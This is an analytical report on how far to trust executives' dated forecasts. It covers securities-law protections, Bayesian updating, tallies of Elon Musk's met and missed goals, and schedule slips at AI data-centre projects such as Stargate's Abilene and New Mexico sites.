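Even if the defence is right, it gives outsiders no reason to expect the event on the date. A company can set its staff an ambitious target and publish a later forecast for everyone else. SpaceX came close to doing this in June. It set the end of 2027 for a demonstration and wrote "as early as 2028" in its prospectus, but its executives also gave investors the earlier date.

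### What the law protects

American law makes it hard to sue over a missed forecast. The safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects companies that already file regular reports with the securities regulator, and their executives, from private lawsuits over forward-looking statements. It applies if the speaker labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. The safe harbour covers only predictions, so it would not protect a false claim that a gigawatt is already running.

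Congress excluded initial public offerings from the safe harbour. A company selling shares to the public for the first time has no record of regular reports, so buyers depend heavily on its prospectus. SpaceX's prospectus therefore falls outside the safe harbour, and the company does not invoke the statute in its two pages of cautionary language. Courts may still find that specific warnings made a forecast harmless, under the older "bespeaks caution" doctrine. That gives a company a strong reason to write "as early as 2028" and list specific risks alongside the date.

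The exclusion also covers other statements made in connection with the offering, which could include the June video and what executives told investors that week. By August the shares were trading, so the safe harbour was available to SpaceX when Musk posted on 24 August, although the quoted post contains no warnings. An investor suing over the post would probably have to prove that Musk knew the date was false, so the suit would probably fail if he sincerely believed it, even if it was unrealistic.

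For example, Tesla shareholders sued over years of statements about the company's driver-assistance technology, including Musk's dates for self-driving cars. In September 2024, Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the federal court in San Francisco dismissed the complaint but let the shareholders revise it. She found that some statements concerned Tesla's plans for the future, and that the shareholders had not shown others to be false. She was deciding whether the complaint met the legal standard for fraud, not whether the dates were reasonable.

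SpaceX's bylaws also require shareholders to bring disputes individually rather than in a class action. SpaceX acknowledged in its prospectus that a small claim could cost a shareholder more than they might recover, and that a court might refuse to enforce parts of these rules. If the rules hold, a missed date is unlikely to cost the company much in court.

### How far a statement should move a reader

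A reader will usually have some idea of an event's probability before an executive speaks. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, gives the effect of the statement:

new odds = old odds × P(statement if the event will happen on time) ÷ P(statement if it will not)

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. A 20% chance is 0.20 ÷ 0.80, or odds of 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds gives the probability again. The two probabilities in the formula are how likely the executive was to make this statement in each case. If they are equal, their ratio is 1 and the statement does not change the odds, however confident it sounds.

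Musk's August date for the first satellite is close to that case. He had already given optimistic dates for AI in space in January, February and June, and he risked nothing by giving another. Suppose a reader begins with a 20% chance that the satellite will launch by the end of 2027, and thinks the probability that Musk would have posted such a date is 95% if the launch were going to be on time and 90% if it were not. The ratio is 1.06, which raises the odds from 0.25 to about 0.26 and the probability from 20% to 21%. These inputs are illustrative, but any two similar probabilities would give much the same result. The reader should not apply the ratio again for each earlier post, because the same motives lay behind them all.

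The post also claimed that SpaceX and Nvidia had already designed the system. Nvidia could contradict that, which makes it harder to invent. If a project that will launch on time has a 90% chance of having a finished design by August 2026, and one that will not has a 60% chance, learning that the design is finished gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5. That would raise the probability of an on-time launch from 20% to about 27%. In this example, most of what the reader learns from the post comes from the claim about the design rather than the date.

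A penalty for lateness makes a false promise expensive. Suppose a builder can sign a contract to finish a data centre by the end of 2027. The contract brings a profit of $20 million, but the builder must pay $50 million if it is late. Its average gain from signing is $20 million minus the chance of being late times $50 million, which is positive only if that chance is below 40%. Signing therefore suggests that the builder puts its chance of being late below 40%.

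That estimate may still be too optimistic, so some builders will sign and finish late. Suppose that 80% of builders who would finish on time sign, compared with 20% of those who would not, a ratio of 4. If the probability of finishing on time again starts at 20%, a signature raises the odds from 0.25 to 1 and the probability to 50%. A smaller penalty would bring the ratio back towards 1. SpaceX spent $7.7 billion on equipment and construction for its AI business in the first three months of 2026, so the FCC's $5 million bond alone would have given it little reason to keep to a schedule.

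The formula can also lower a probability. SpaceX's lawyers would have put risk warnings in the prospectus whether or not the project was on schedule, so the warnings have a ratio near 1. The date "as early as 2028" is more informative, because a company selling shares had good reason to write 2027 if it could defend that date. Suppose SpaceX had a 30% chance of writing 2028 if deployment was going to begin in 2027, and an 80% chance if it was not. The ratio is 0.375, and a 20% chance of deployment in 2027 falls to about 9%. The date lowers the probability of launching one test satellite in 2027 by less, because a test launch is a different event from deployment.

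## Elon Musk's dated goals and how many were met

How often a speaker met earlier dates can supply the starting probability for Bayes' theorem. Musk has the best-documented record of any technology executive, because he has set hundreds of dates in public and several groups have counted how many he met. The share met on time ranges from 11% to 35% across these counts, largely because the groups counted differently.

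### The New York Times count

Grind, Ewing and colleagues at the New York Times published the largest count, *NYT Analysis*, in June 2026, shortly before SpaceX's initial public offering. They reviewed more than 69,000 of Musk's posts and public comments from 15 years and found 602 business goals with a deadline. The goals concerned Tesla, SpaceX, xAI, the social network X, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the Boring Company, which digs tunnels.

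陈 (2026) gives the fullest account of their method in *马斯克，十五年画了600多张“饼”，实现不到三分之一*. The reporters read posts from 2011 to January 2026 and the records of 19 Tesla investor calls since 2021. They left out podcasts and press interviews, so the count excludes Musk's interview forecasts about AI in space. The Indian broadcaster NDTV gives the results as percentages, and the table also converts these into approximate numbers of goals.

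| Outcome | Share | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Met on time | 19% | 114 |
| Met late or never met | 35% | 211 |
| Impossible to check | 33% | 199 |
| Not yet due | 13% | 78 |

The Daily Beast wrote that Musk had delivered fewer than one in five of his goals as promised. That is correct as a share of all 602 goals, but it counts a goal due in 2030 the same as one he missed. Among goals that were due and that the reporters could check, the on-time rate is 19 ÷ (19 + 35), or about 35%.

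The largest source of doubt is the 33 goals that nobody could check, because they had no public update or were too vague to measure. If Musk met all of them on time, his rate for goals already due would be (19 + 33) ÷ 87, about 60%. If he met none, it would be 19 ÷ 87, about 22%. The 35% figure is right only if he met them as often as the others. Companies usually publicise their successes, so silence about a goal suggests a miss, though Musk may have met many small goals that nobody reported.

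陈 instead reports that Musk met 30% of the 602 goals on time, which would raise the on-time rate to 56% (30 out of 54). NDTV, The Daily Beast and 魏 (2026), in *馬斯克602項目標承諾 紐時分析僅19％準時達成*, all support the lower figure of 19%. The 30% may include goals that Musk met up to a year late, a test the reporters applied to SpaceX's goals.

### The figures for 2015 and 2020

Musk met nearly three-quarters of the goals he set in 2015 and under half of those he set in 2020. Both shares are well above his overall 19%, but 魏 counts only 13 goals in 2015 and 27 in 2020. He therefore probably met nine of the 2015 goals and at most 13 of the 2020 goals, or at most about 22 of the 114 he met on time. Across all the other years, he met between 16% and 20% of his goals.

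Those other years include the recent ones, when he set far more goals. FlowingData (2026), a site about statistical charts, noted that the number of goals he met each year had changed little over five years while the number he set had grown. Recent goals are also less likely to have come due, which lowers a year's share of goals met even if Musk has missed none.

The two figures probably exaggerate how much his record has worsened. 陈 describes the 2015 goals as eventually achieved and the 2020 goals as achieved on schedule, which is a harder test. The 2015 goals have also had a decade to be achieved. There are only 13 of them, so one more or one fewer success changes the share by eight percentage points. A fair comparison would use the on-time rate for each year, counting only goals that were due and checkable.

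### Musk's own standard

In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison, Musk said he usually tries to pick "a deadline that I at least think is at the 50th percentile", and added that "it'll be late half the time". Dwarkesh Podcast and Collison's show, Cheeky Pint, both published transcripts that include these quotes.

Patel had asked how Musk's companies move so fast, and Musk's answer was partly about managing staff. He argued that a team given five years for a job will take five years. In a post of 12 October 2024, reprinted by the share-trading platform Moomoo, he also gave even odds for his "time-based predictions", so the odds seem to apply to more than internal deadlines. He also complained that the press never mentions the predictions that come true early.

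An on-time rate of 35% falls short of that standard. To reach half, Musk would have had to meet about 74% of the goals that nobody could check, roughly twice his rate on the rest. His complaint about the press is partly fair for counts that rely on news reports. But the New York Times reporters started from his own posts, so their count could include goals that no journalist had written about.

### Two smaller counts

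*How good is Elon Musk at predicting the future?*, by Spencer Greenberg and M., found 43 of Musk's predictions whose deadlines had passed, of which seven (16%) had come true on time. Greenberg, who founded the reasoning-skills website Clearer Thinking, and M. searched X for words such as "predict" and "will", searched Google, and asked OpenAI's Deep Research tool for more examples. They left out predictions that almost anyone would have made and events that Musk could bring about simply by deciding to. They included some forecasts unrelated to his companies, such as one about a property crash in China.

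If each of the 43 predictions independently had a 50% chance of coming true, seven or fewer would come true about once in 220,000 tries. The predictions aren't independent, since one delay can spoil several about the same product, but the success rate is still too low to attribute to chance.

Hudson Labs (2026), a company that makes software for financial research, listed 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. In July 2026 it scored whether each had come true by its deadline. The first 47 entries, which run to January 2022, are the best ones to count because only two of them are not yet due. Of the other 45, eight came true on time, 36 did not, and Hudson Labs left one unresolved. The on-time rate is therefore 8 of the 44 resolved predictions, or 18%.

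| Count | Coverage | On time | Due and checkable | On-time rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grind and colleagues | Musk's companies, 2011 to January 2026 | about 114 | about 325 | 35% |
| Hudson Labs | Tesla, February 2019 to January 2022 | 8 | 44 | 18% |
| Greenberg and M. | All subjects | 7 | 43 | 16% |

Part of the gap probably comes from how people searched for Musk's goals. A search through 69,000 posts finds modest goals as well as famous ones, while a search for "Musk predictions" mostly finds bold claims that attracted attention. Greenberg and M. accept that journalists may have made his failures easier to find than his successes, and they published their spreadsheet so that readers could add missing cases.

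The analysts also treated vague wording differently. The New York Times reporters set aside a third of the goals as impossible to check. Hudson Labs turned loose phrases into dates, reading "a couple of months" from late January 2020 as 31 March and "summer 2020" as the September equinox. This keeps more claims in the count, but the result then depends on how the analyst chooses the dates.

Hudson Labs also sets strict thresholds. Musk said in January 2020 that Tesla should comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries that year. Tesla delivered 499,550, and Hudson Labs scored the prediction as a miss. But two of its eight successes are announcements of where Tesla would build a factory, which Greenberg and M. would probably have excluded because the decision was Musk's own. Without them, the success rate falls to 6 of 42, or 14%.

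### Promises made more than once

Musk often replaces a missed date with a new one. He gave three successive dates for Battery Day, Tesla's presentation of its battery technology, which took place in September 2020. Hudson Labs counted three misses for this one event. Ten of the 36 misses it counted in total concern self-driving cars or robotaxis, Tesla's planned driverless taxis.

Counting each project once raises the on-time rate from 18% to 25%. This merges the ten self-driving misses into one, also merges the repeated dates for Battery Day and for Tesla's self-driving subscription, and leaves 32 entries. This method is generous to Musk because his self-driving forecasts covered different goals, including a car in which the driver could sleep, a coast-to-coast trip without intervention, and a million robotaxis.

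The New York Times count also includes repeated goals. More than 60 of the 602 goals concern self-driving and 19 concern Mars. Even if all of these were due, checkable and missed, removing them would raise Musk's on-time rate only from 35% to about 46%, so repetition alone cannot explain why the rate is below 50%.

Counting every date separately is the right method for judging a new date, since it measures how often the speaker's dates prove correct, but each project should be counted once when judging whether the speaker's companies finish what they start.

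### Projects that are still unfinished

Overdue projects make the average delay harder to calculate, because nobody yet knows how late they will be. MuskOmeter's *Tracking Elon Musk Predictions*, a satirical website with a serious list, tracks 94 predictions: 8 successes, 14 that came true late, 5 partly fulfilled, 46 failures and 21 pending. The site reports that late things take, on average, twice as long as promised. That average can include only things that have happened, so it leaves out the 46 failures.

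The site's accuracy score of 24% gives half a point for each late success. Excluding late successes, 8 of the 73 predictions that are no longer pending succeeded, or 11%.

The effect on the average can be large. In an invented example, five data centres were all due on 1 January 2025, and an analyst looks at them two years later.

| Site | Slip known on 1 January 2027 | Final slip |
|---|---|---|
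| A | 0 months | 0 months |
| B | 4 months | 4 months |
| C | 8 months | 8 months |
| D | unfinished, 24 months so far | 30 months |
| E | unfinished, 24 months so far | 48 months |

If the analyst drops the unfinished sites, D and E, the average slip is (0 + 4 + 8) ÷ 3, or 4 months. If the analyst instead counts the 24 months that each has already slipped, the average is 12 months, which is the lowest the final average can be. Once both sites have opened, the average is 18 months, so dropping the two worst cases gave less than a quarter of the true figure.

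The median, the middle value when the slips are in order, is safer. It is 8 months in this example, and the analyst could have known that in January 2027, because D and E would have longer slips than C whenever they finished. The median works as long as more than half of the projects have finished. When projects fell due at different times, statisticians often use a method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. For each month after the deadline, it takes the projects that were still unfinished and that analysts have been able to follow for that long, and calculates the share completed in that month. An unfinished project is therefore included for as long as it has been overdue.

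The on-time rate has a smaller version of this problem. An analyst who counts goals met early but leaves out all others not yet due can overstate the rate, because some of the omitted goals may be missed. A goal should be counted only after its deadline has passed, even if the speaker met it early.

### Building compared with inventing

The share of goals Musk met varies widely by type. The next table sorts the 44 scored entries from Hudson Labs by what he said would happen.

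| Kind of goal | On time | What the misses looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Self-driving and robotaxis | 1 of 11 | Years late, or still not achieved |
| Opening a factory | 1 of 3 | About three months late |
| Announcing a factory's location | 2 of 2 | None |
| Starting production or delivery of a vehicle | 1 of 4 | From 10 days to 23 months late |
| A vehicle's price or range | 0 of 3 | Cybertruck, Tesla's pickup, cost $60,990 instead of $39,900 |
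| Vehicle output and sales | 1 of 7 | Often under 30% short |
| Batteries, energy storage and solar roofs | 0 of 6 | Often a small fraction of the target |
| Other | 2 of 8 | Three to seven months late |

Tesla's Shanghai plant met its date, but the plants near Berlin and in Texas were due in 2021 and delivered their first cars months late, in March and April 2022. Tesla missed by much more when a goal required a new product or manufacturing process. Musk aimed to produce battery cells at a rate of 100 gigawatt-hours a year in 2022, but by December Tesla had reached a rate of only a few. He also aimed for 1,000 solar roofs a week, but an outside estimate put the best quarter at about 32 a week.

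Three factories are too few to give a reliable rate, but xAI's construction in Memphis fits the same pattern. Colossus 1 was close to the time Musk claimed, and Colossus 2 was some months late. A data centre on the ground is much more like a factory than a self-driving car.

Musk has met dates even for new technology when the goal was a demonstration or a limited release. Tesla released a test version of its self-driving software on 20 October 2020, the day he had named, and showed a walking robot prototype in 2022, as he had said it probably would. He did badly on goals that required the technology to work at scale.

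SpaceX's record is harder to compare with Tesla's. Of about 150 goals for the company, Musk met 32% within a year of the target date, and 19% were more than a year late or never met. The rest were too vague or too far off to check. Musk therefore met 63% of the checkable goals (32 ÷ 51), but this figure includes goals met up to a year late, so it does not show that SpaceX is more punctual than his other companies.

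New Market Pitch's *SpaceX Milestone Tracker (2026)* reports that SpaceX met 16% of its dated milestones on time and 31% late, with 53% undelivered as of April. New Market Pitch, which sells market research, puts the usual delay for engineering milestones at two to five years, but its four examples don't entirely fit that range. Starship's first orbit and the first catch of its booster were each less than two years late, while the Falcon Heavy rocket was five years late and the Crew Dragon capsule three. SpaceX missed every Mars date that had passed.

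Musk did better on one set of goals that had a long deadline and a financial reward. Tesla's 2012 stock plan set 20 milestones for him to reach by 2022, and Fortune (2016) reported that he had already achieved 12, which entitled him to options worth $1.6 billion. He had ten years to reach these milestones, whereas he says his public dates are the most aggressive ones he thinks he has an even chance of meeting.

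### Late or never

Musk's usual defence is that he delivers in the end. CNN (2019) quoted him saying "I get it done," and in the October 2024 post he wrote that his predictions very rarely fail to come true over time. The Hudson Labs entries partly support this. Of the 36 misses, 13 concern something that happened after the deadline, including the Berlin plant, the Cybertruck and a small paid robotaxi service in Austin. That service began in June 2025 with about ten cars, each with a safety monitor, and in 2026 Tesla offered rides without a monitor in three Texas cities.

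But "over time" removes the deadline, and as Greenberg and M. point out, a prediction without a deadline can never be false, only true or not true yet. Some of the missed goals also cannot be met late. Musk's forecast that Tesla would make 500,000 cars in 2019 failed for good when the year ended. In April 2026 he admitted that Teslas with the older Hardware 3 computer could not run the self-driving software he had promised their owners in 2023.

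His record therefore justifies discounting his dates, but not predicting that he will never deliver. The Cybertruck was expected in 2021 and reached its first customers in November 2023, about two years late, so anyone who concluded in 2022 that it would never arrive was also wrong. A late product can still disappoint the people who waited for it. Tesla will wind down Cybertruck production around the middle of 2027, according to The Irish Times' *The Cybertruck flopped, but investors are still buying Musk’s moonshots* (2026).

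A reasonable starting probability that Musk will meet a new date is between 15% and 35%, depending on the kind of project. For a building of a familiar type, the most likely error is a delay of some months. For a project that depends on technology nobody has yet made work at scale, the record gives no reliable average delay, because many of his earlier promises of that kind are still unfinished.

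## Promised and actual dates at other companies' AI sites

Musk's on-time rate would matter less if everyone who builds at this scale were equally late. Other companies have given dates for large AI sites, and outsiders can check some of those dates against satellite images, permits and company accounts. OpenAI's partners met several dates, most of them for single buildings, but missed others by months. Their New Mexico site may open about two years late.

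### Stargate's $500 billion and 10 gigawatts

In January 2025, OpenAI, Oracle, SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX announced Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres for OpenAI. The partners promised $500 billion and aimed to secure 10 GW of capacity, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026). Connect CRE's *Early Phase of Abilene AI Project Up and Running* calls Stargate a four-year effort, which puts the deadline in January 2029.

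The promise is hard to check because "locking in" a gigawatt could mean signing a contract for it or running chips on it. The partners could also reach 10 GW well before spending $500 billion. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, 10 GW would cost about $380 billion if it means IT power and about $270 billion if it means the whole site's draw.

Heise's *OpenAI, Oracle and Meta in the race for the largest gigawatt supercomputers* reported that the Stargate joint venture had signed no contracts and that Oracle and OpenAI were building without SoftBank. In July 2025 the two companies agreed to add 4.5 GW, which by OpenAI's count brought the capacity "under development" to over 5 GW, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle, OpenAI add 4.5 GW of Stargate AI capacity*. In September they showed journalists a half-finished campus in Abilene, Texas, and joined SoftBank in announcing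 five more sites, as Fortune (2025) reported.

All seven American sites were under active development by April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. The table combines Epoch AI's projections with the dates Oracle gave investors in June.

| Site | Planned whole-site power | Oracle's date for first delivery | Epoch AI's date for full size | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | Already delivering | Q4 2026 | All eight buildings probably running, 1 November 2026 |
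| Shackelford County, Texas | 2 GW | First half of 2027 | Q4 2028 | No IT power, 8 July 2026 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | First half of 2027 | Q4 2028 | Under construction, 17 September 2026 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Second half of 2027 | Q4 2028 | Foundations, April 2026 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Second half of 2027 | Q4 2028 | Foundations, April 2026 |
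| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Not an Oracle site | Q4 2028 | Roof going onto first building, March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Not an Oracle site | Unknown | Some land cleared, April 2026 |

If all of Abilene was running in November 2026, Stargate had reached about 12% of its planned 10 GW with 44% of the time to its deadline gone. That does not prove it is late, because a site supplies no capacity until its first building opens. But Epoch AI expected five of the sites to reach full size in the last quarter of 2028, so a delay of more than three months at any of them would make that site miss the deadline.

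If signing a contract is enough, OpenAI has arguably kept the promise already. In August 2026 it leased a 10 GW campus from SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

The partners have also dropped or postponed parts of the plan. They halted data centres in the UK and Norway, which MEED presents as part of a wider retreat amid slow permits, strained grids and energy costs. These are changes of plan, and without an opening date no one can measure a delay. OpenAI gave up expanding Abilene to 2.1 GW, saying it would put the capacity elsewhere, and Microsoft took over the 900 MW next door, according to the Associated Press's *Microsoft takes over a Texas AI data center expansion* (2026).

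In December 2025, Oracle postponed delivery of several OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED. Yet in June 2026, Oracle still promised first deliveries at four sites in 2027. Both statements can be true if the December delay applied to the sites' full capacity, which Epoch AI also expects in 2028. OpenAI's date for SoftBank's two sites, Milam County and Lordstown, looks at least as optimistic. OpenAI announced that they could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027, but Epoch AI does not expect Milam County to reach its 1.2 GW until late 2028.

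### Abilene and Shackelford County

Abilene has the longest record of any Stargate site. Work began there at the end of May 2024, and in 2025 the partners planned to complete all eight buildings by mid-2026, according to Connect CRE. By January 2026, Construction Owners' *Stargate AI Data Center Nears Completion in Abilene* (2026) gave the end of the year as the completion date.

Regulatory filings also give dates for individual buildings, and the first two were ready on time or very close to it. Interior work on Building 1 was due in September 2025, and the developer, Crusoe, announced on 30 September that the first phase was live. The data halls in Building 2 were due on 24 December, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that the building looked as finished as Building 1 by 15 January.

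Whether Building 4 at Abilene was on time may depend on whether its date meant a finished building or running chips. It was due by March 2026 and looked complete in an image from 24 March, but fewer cars were parked outside than at the first two buildings. On 22 April Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational at Abilene, about as much as two buildings use. Epoch AI had estimated twice that and corrected its figure. It now thinks Buildings 3 and 4 started running around 23 May, about two months after the builders may have finished Building 4.

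On 10 June Clay Magouyrk, one of Oracle's two chief executives, gave a more exact forecast. He told investors that Oracle had delivered 42% of Abilene's capacity and would deliver another 35% within 90 days, for a total of 77%, and the rest in the following quarter, according to the transcript in moomoo's *Oracle Q4 FY2026 earnings conference call*. Ninety-two days later he reported that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75% of the capacity, as quoted in Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

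His forecast for the whole company was less accurate. He said deliveries in the quarter would be "approaching 1 GW", and they came to 850 MW. But "approaching" sets no threshold, so he could defend the forecast.

Epoch AI estimates that the last two buildings were running by 1 November, which would bring the site to 824 MW of IT power. That date comes from the pace of Building 3, since Magouyrk gave none in September. If it is right, the campus reached full size about four months after the original mid-2026 date. Colossus 2 had a similar delay but was built faster, reaching a similar size in under 16 months, compared with 29 months from the first land clearing at Abilene.

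In early April 2026, the satellite-analysis firm SynMax found that builders in Shackelford County, 20 km away, had cleared six plots but begun visible work on only one, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, which cited the Financial Times. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. Construction executives blamed a shortage of electricians and pipe fitters. OpenAI and Oracle replied that they were on schedule.

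Both sides could be right, because they may have meant different events. Tom's Hardware gave the second half of 2026 as the delivery date for the entire 1.4 GW project. According to Epoch AI, though, the developer Vantage had promised only the first building by late 2026, and meant that it would hand the building over to the tenant by then, before any chips were running. In June, Oracle's date for customers was the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* listed no IT power at the site on 8 July.

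Oracle also reported in June that 115 MW of power was available in Shackelford County more than a month ahead of schedule. In March, according to Fortune (2026), Magouyrk had said that Oracle delivered over 400 MW to customers in one quarter, 90% of it on or ahead of schedule. Oracle measured these deliveries against its own schedule, so if it had moved a date back before the quarter began, a delivery that missed the original date would still count as on time.

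### Oracle's site in New Mexico

In September 2025, Oracle contracted for Project Jupiter, a campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico. On 10 June 2026, it told investors that customer deliveries there would begin in the first half of 2027. Eight days later, Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, forecast that the site would not have power until 2029.

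The disagreement is about the two gas-turbine plants that were to generate the campus's own electricity. The permit applications put each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions just below the 250 tons a year at which it would count as a major source of pollution. State officials found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. They received roughly 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision from April to July 2026.

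In April Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and switched to fuel cells, which make electricity from gas without burning it in a turbine and would emit about 37 tons a year. The fuel cells still need gas, and all of it was to arrive through one new pipeline. The pipeline company, Transwestern, had agreed to start service on 15 August 2026, but several authorities stood in the way:

- On 20 March the state land office refused to let the pipeline cross state land.
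- On 13 April the staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves such pipelines, objected that the state's historic preservation office had not signed off.
- On 15 May, after a 30-day period to fix that problem had run out, FERC opened a full review and asked for routes that avoid state land. Transwestern later stated under oath that no workable one existed.

In August, Transwestern gave regulators a new opening date for the pipeline, 1 February 2027, according to *Pipeline for $165 Billion Oracle Data Center Delayed to Next Year* (Stan, 2026). The state's land commissioner had refused the route for a second time on 15 July because of its water use and emissions.

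The state Supreme Court helped Oracle on 17 September by unanimously lifting a stay on the site's air permit (Salas, 2026, *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit*). But in October New Mexico's attorney general called FERC's review of the pipeline "inadequate" (Bowling, 2026, *New Mexico AG challenges federal commission's review*). At the end of October, neither the state's environment department nor a hearing officer would rule on the air permit's timetable, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic.

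Oracle's own actions also suggest doubt. In September it sent the developer a notice of force majeure, a contract clause that excuses a party when events outside its control prevent it from meeting its obligations. It wanted to delay its payments if the site failed to open in 2028 as planned, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in KSL's *Oracle cites 'force majeure' to shield itself on data center*. Oracle said the project "remains on our planned schedule".

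That statement is hard to test, because the schedule could mean the 2028 opening in the Bloomberg report or the first deliveries in early 2027 that Oracle had promised in June. The notice matters more, because it shows that Oracle thought a delay likely enough to protect itself, although Wheatley (2026), in *Oracle issues 'force majeure' notice to developer of New Mexico data center*, notes that Oracle was not trying to leave the deal.

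The first half of 2027 now looks unlikely. Even if the pipeline opened on its new date, Oracle would have five months to start the fuel cells and install chips, and the pipeline still needs land that the state has refused twice. The 2029 forecast is also uncertain, because Knuhtsen and colleagues made it before Transwestern named the February date, and Oracle has since said that it is "reimagining" the power plan, which might reduce its need for the pipeline. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* still projected full size for the last quarter of 2028 in its September update.

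### Nebius, Core Scientific and CoreWeave

Smaller companies have missed dates for more ordinary reasons. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, hired the developer DataOne to build its main American campus in New Jersey. In March 2025 DataOne aimed to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, although it had never built a data centre in the US. Its published schedule allowed slightly more time, with 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September and 100 MW by the end of the year.

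Late deliveries from suppliers delayed the work by two months. The walls and roof then went up very fast, but fitting the cooling and electrical equipment took far longer. In September an executive said the full 50 MW was about to be delivered, while satellite images showed chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the first 25 MW started around October and the full 50 MW in January or February 2026. The job took ten or eleven months instead of four, which they still consider very fast for the industry. In June 2026 they reported continuing delays at the site.

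Core Scientific, which builds and runs data centres for other companies, had promised to begin deliveries to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, by mid-2025. Early that year it announced an expansion of its site in Denton, Texas, and forecast 250 MW across its CoreWeave sites by the end of 2025. It also reported permit problems and design changes for Nvidia's new chips, and by the summer it was blaming weather and construction delays too. On 29 October several buildings at Denton still had no chillers, so Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that Core Scientific would miss its end-of-2025 date.

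CoreWeave forecast 1.7 GW of active power, as opposed to power it has only contracted for, by the end of 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe their own forecast of 1.7 GW as a success because it matched the company's, but that agreement doesn't show that either forecast is right, and the deadline is 31 December. CoreWeave's target is also easier to meet than a date for one site, since the company can make up for a late building in Denton with an early one elsewhere.

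### Meta's tents and Prometheus

In the spring of 2025, Meta began putting AI chips in large fabric tents, with prefabricated power and cooling units, so that it did not have to wait for its permanent buildings to be finished. At one site it began clearing land on 27 April and had the first structures standing eight weeks later. The site came online faster than any of the other 137 projects in SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026).

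Meta's 11 projects together still took longer than the industry average. SynMax leaves the tents out of its median build time because they serve a special purpose and are riskier to operate. The tents are also weak evidence of whether Meta keeps its dates, because even a fast build can be judged on time only if someone promised a date for it.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in July 2025 that Prometheus, a 1 GW site in Ohio, would come online in 2026. The site will use both grid and on-site power, according to Latitude Media, which also lists Meta among the companies that do not share their project timelines. Zuckerberg's deadline is the end of December 2026, and either a single running building or the full gigawatt could meet it.

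### What separated kept dates from missed ones

The table lists the dates from these sites that can be scored.

| Event | Stated date | What happened | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Building 1 | September 2025 | Running around 26 September | None |
| Abilene, Building 2 | 24 December 2025 | Looked finished by 15 January | Three weeks at most |
| Abilene, Building 4 | By March 2026 | Looked finished on 24 March, running around 23 May | None for construction, about two months for running |
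| Abilene, all eight buildings | Mid-2026 | Probably running by 1 November | About four months |
| Abilene, 77% delivered | 8 September 2026 | 75% on 10 September | Two percentage points short |
| Shackelford County, 115 MW of power | Not published | Available by 10 June 2026 | Over a month early, by Oracle's account |
| New Mexico, gas pipeline | 15 August 2026 | New date of 1 February 2027 | At least five and a half months |
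| Nebius, 25 MW | July 2025 | Around October | About three months |
| Nebius, 50 MW | September 2025 | January or February 2026 | Four or five months |
| Nebius, 100 MW | December 2025 | About 25 MW in mid-December | At least a month |
| Core Scientific, 250 MW | December 2025 | Several buildings without chillers on 29 October | Unknown |

Power seems to be the biggest factor in whether these sites meet their dates. Abilene's first two buildings could use a 200 MW substation from 2022, while the rest of the campus needed a new 1 GW substation that was still unfinished in September 2025. Oracle, OpenAI and Crusoe were involved in all eight buildings, so experience cannot explain the difference in timing. The New Mexico site has an $18 billion loan, a large tenant and crews at work, but its date still depends on a pipeline.

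Permits cause delays that money cannot shorten. Oracle could replace turbines with fuel cells within months, but it couldn't make the land commissioner change her mind. At Denton, permit problems caused shorter delays because Core Scientific could resolve them with its customer.

Getting equipment on time depends partly on ordering it early. Many critical electrical parts take over a year to arrive, and buyers of on-site power systems commonly pay 10% to 15% in advance to hold a place in the queue, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. But one of the New Mexico permit applications listed two possible turbine models, with the choice "depending on availability for purchase", which suggests that nobody had yet secured the turbines.

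The evidence is mixed on how much a builder's experience matters. DataOne was new to the US, and Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that an experienced operator would have allowed for most of Core Scientific's problems. A researcher at Sightline Climate, which tracks data-centre projects, also found the longest delays among newer and smaller companies, according to Latitude Media. SynMax, however, concluded from Meta's results that the construction method matters more than the company. Both views can be true, because SynMax studied how fast Meta built, while the others looked at whether companies allowed enough time.

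Knuhtsen and colleagues consider a project past its riskiest phase once it has at least two of secured land, a defined power source and approved permits, and preferably all three. In June 2026 the New Mexico site had the land for its buildings but no assured gas supply or final air permit, so it would have failed this test while Oracle was still promising early 2027. But Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote the test after seeing which projects ran late, so its success on their own examples is weak evidence that it would work on new ones.

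A date that an executive gives late in construction also deserves more trust than one given on the day of the announcement, whoever the executive is. Magouyrk's forecast for Abilene covered a 90-day period, when the buildings were already standing, and it was almost exact. DataOne set its dates before it had ordered or installed much of the equipment.

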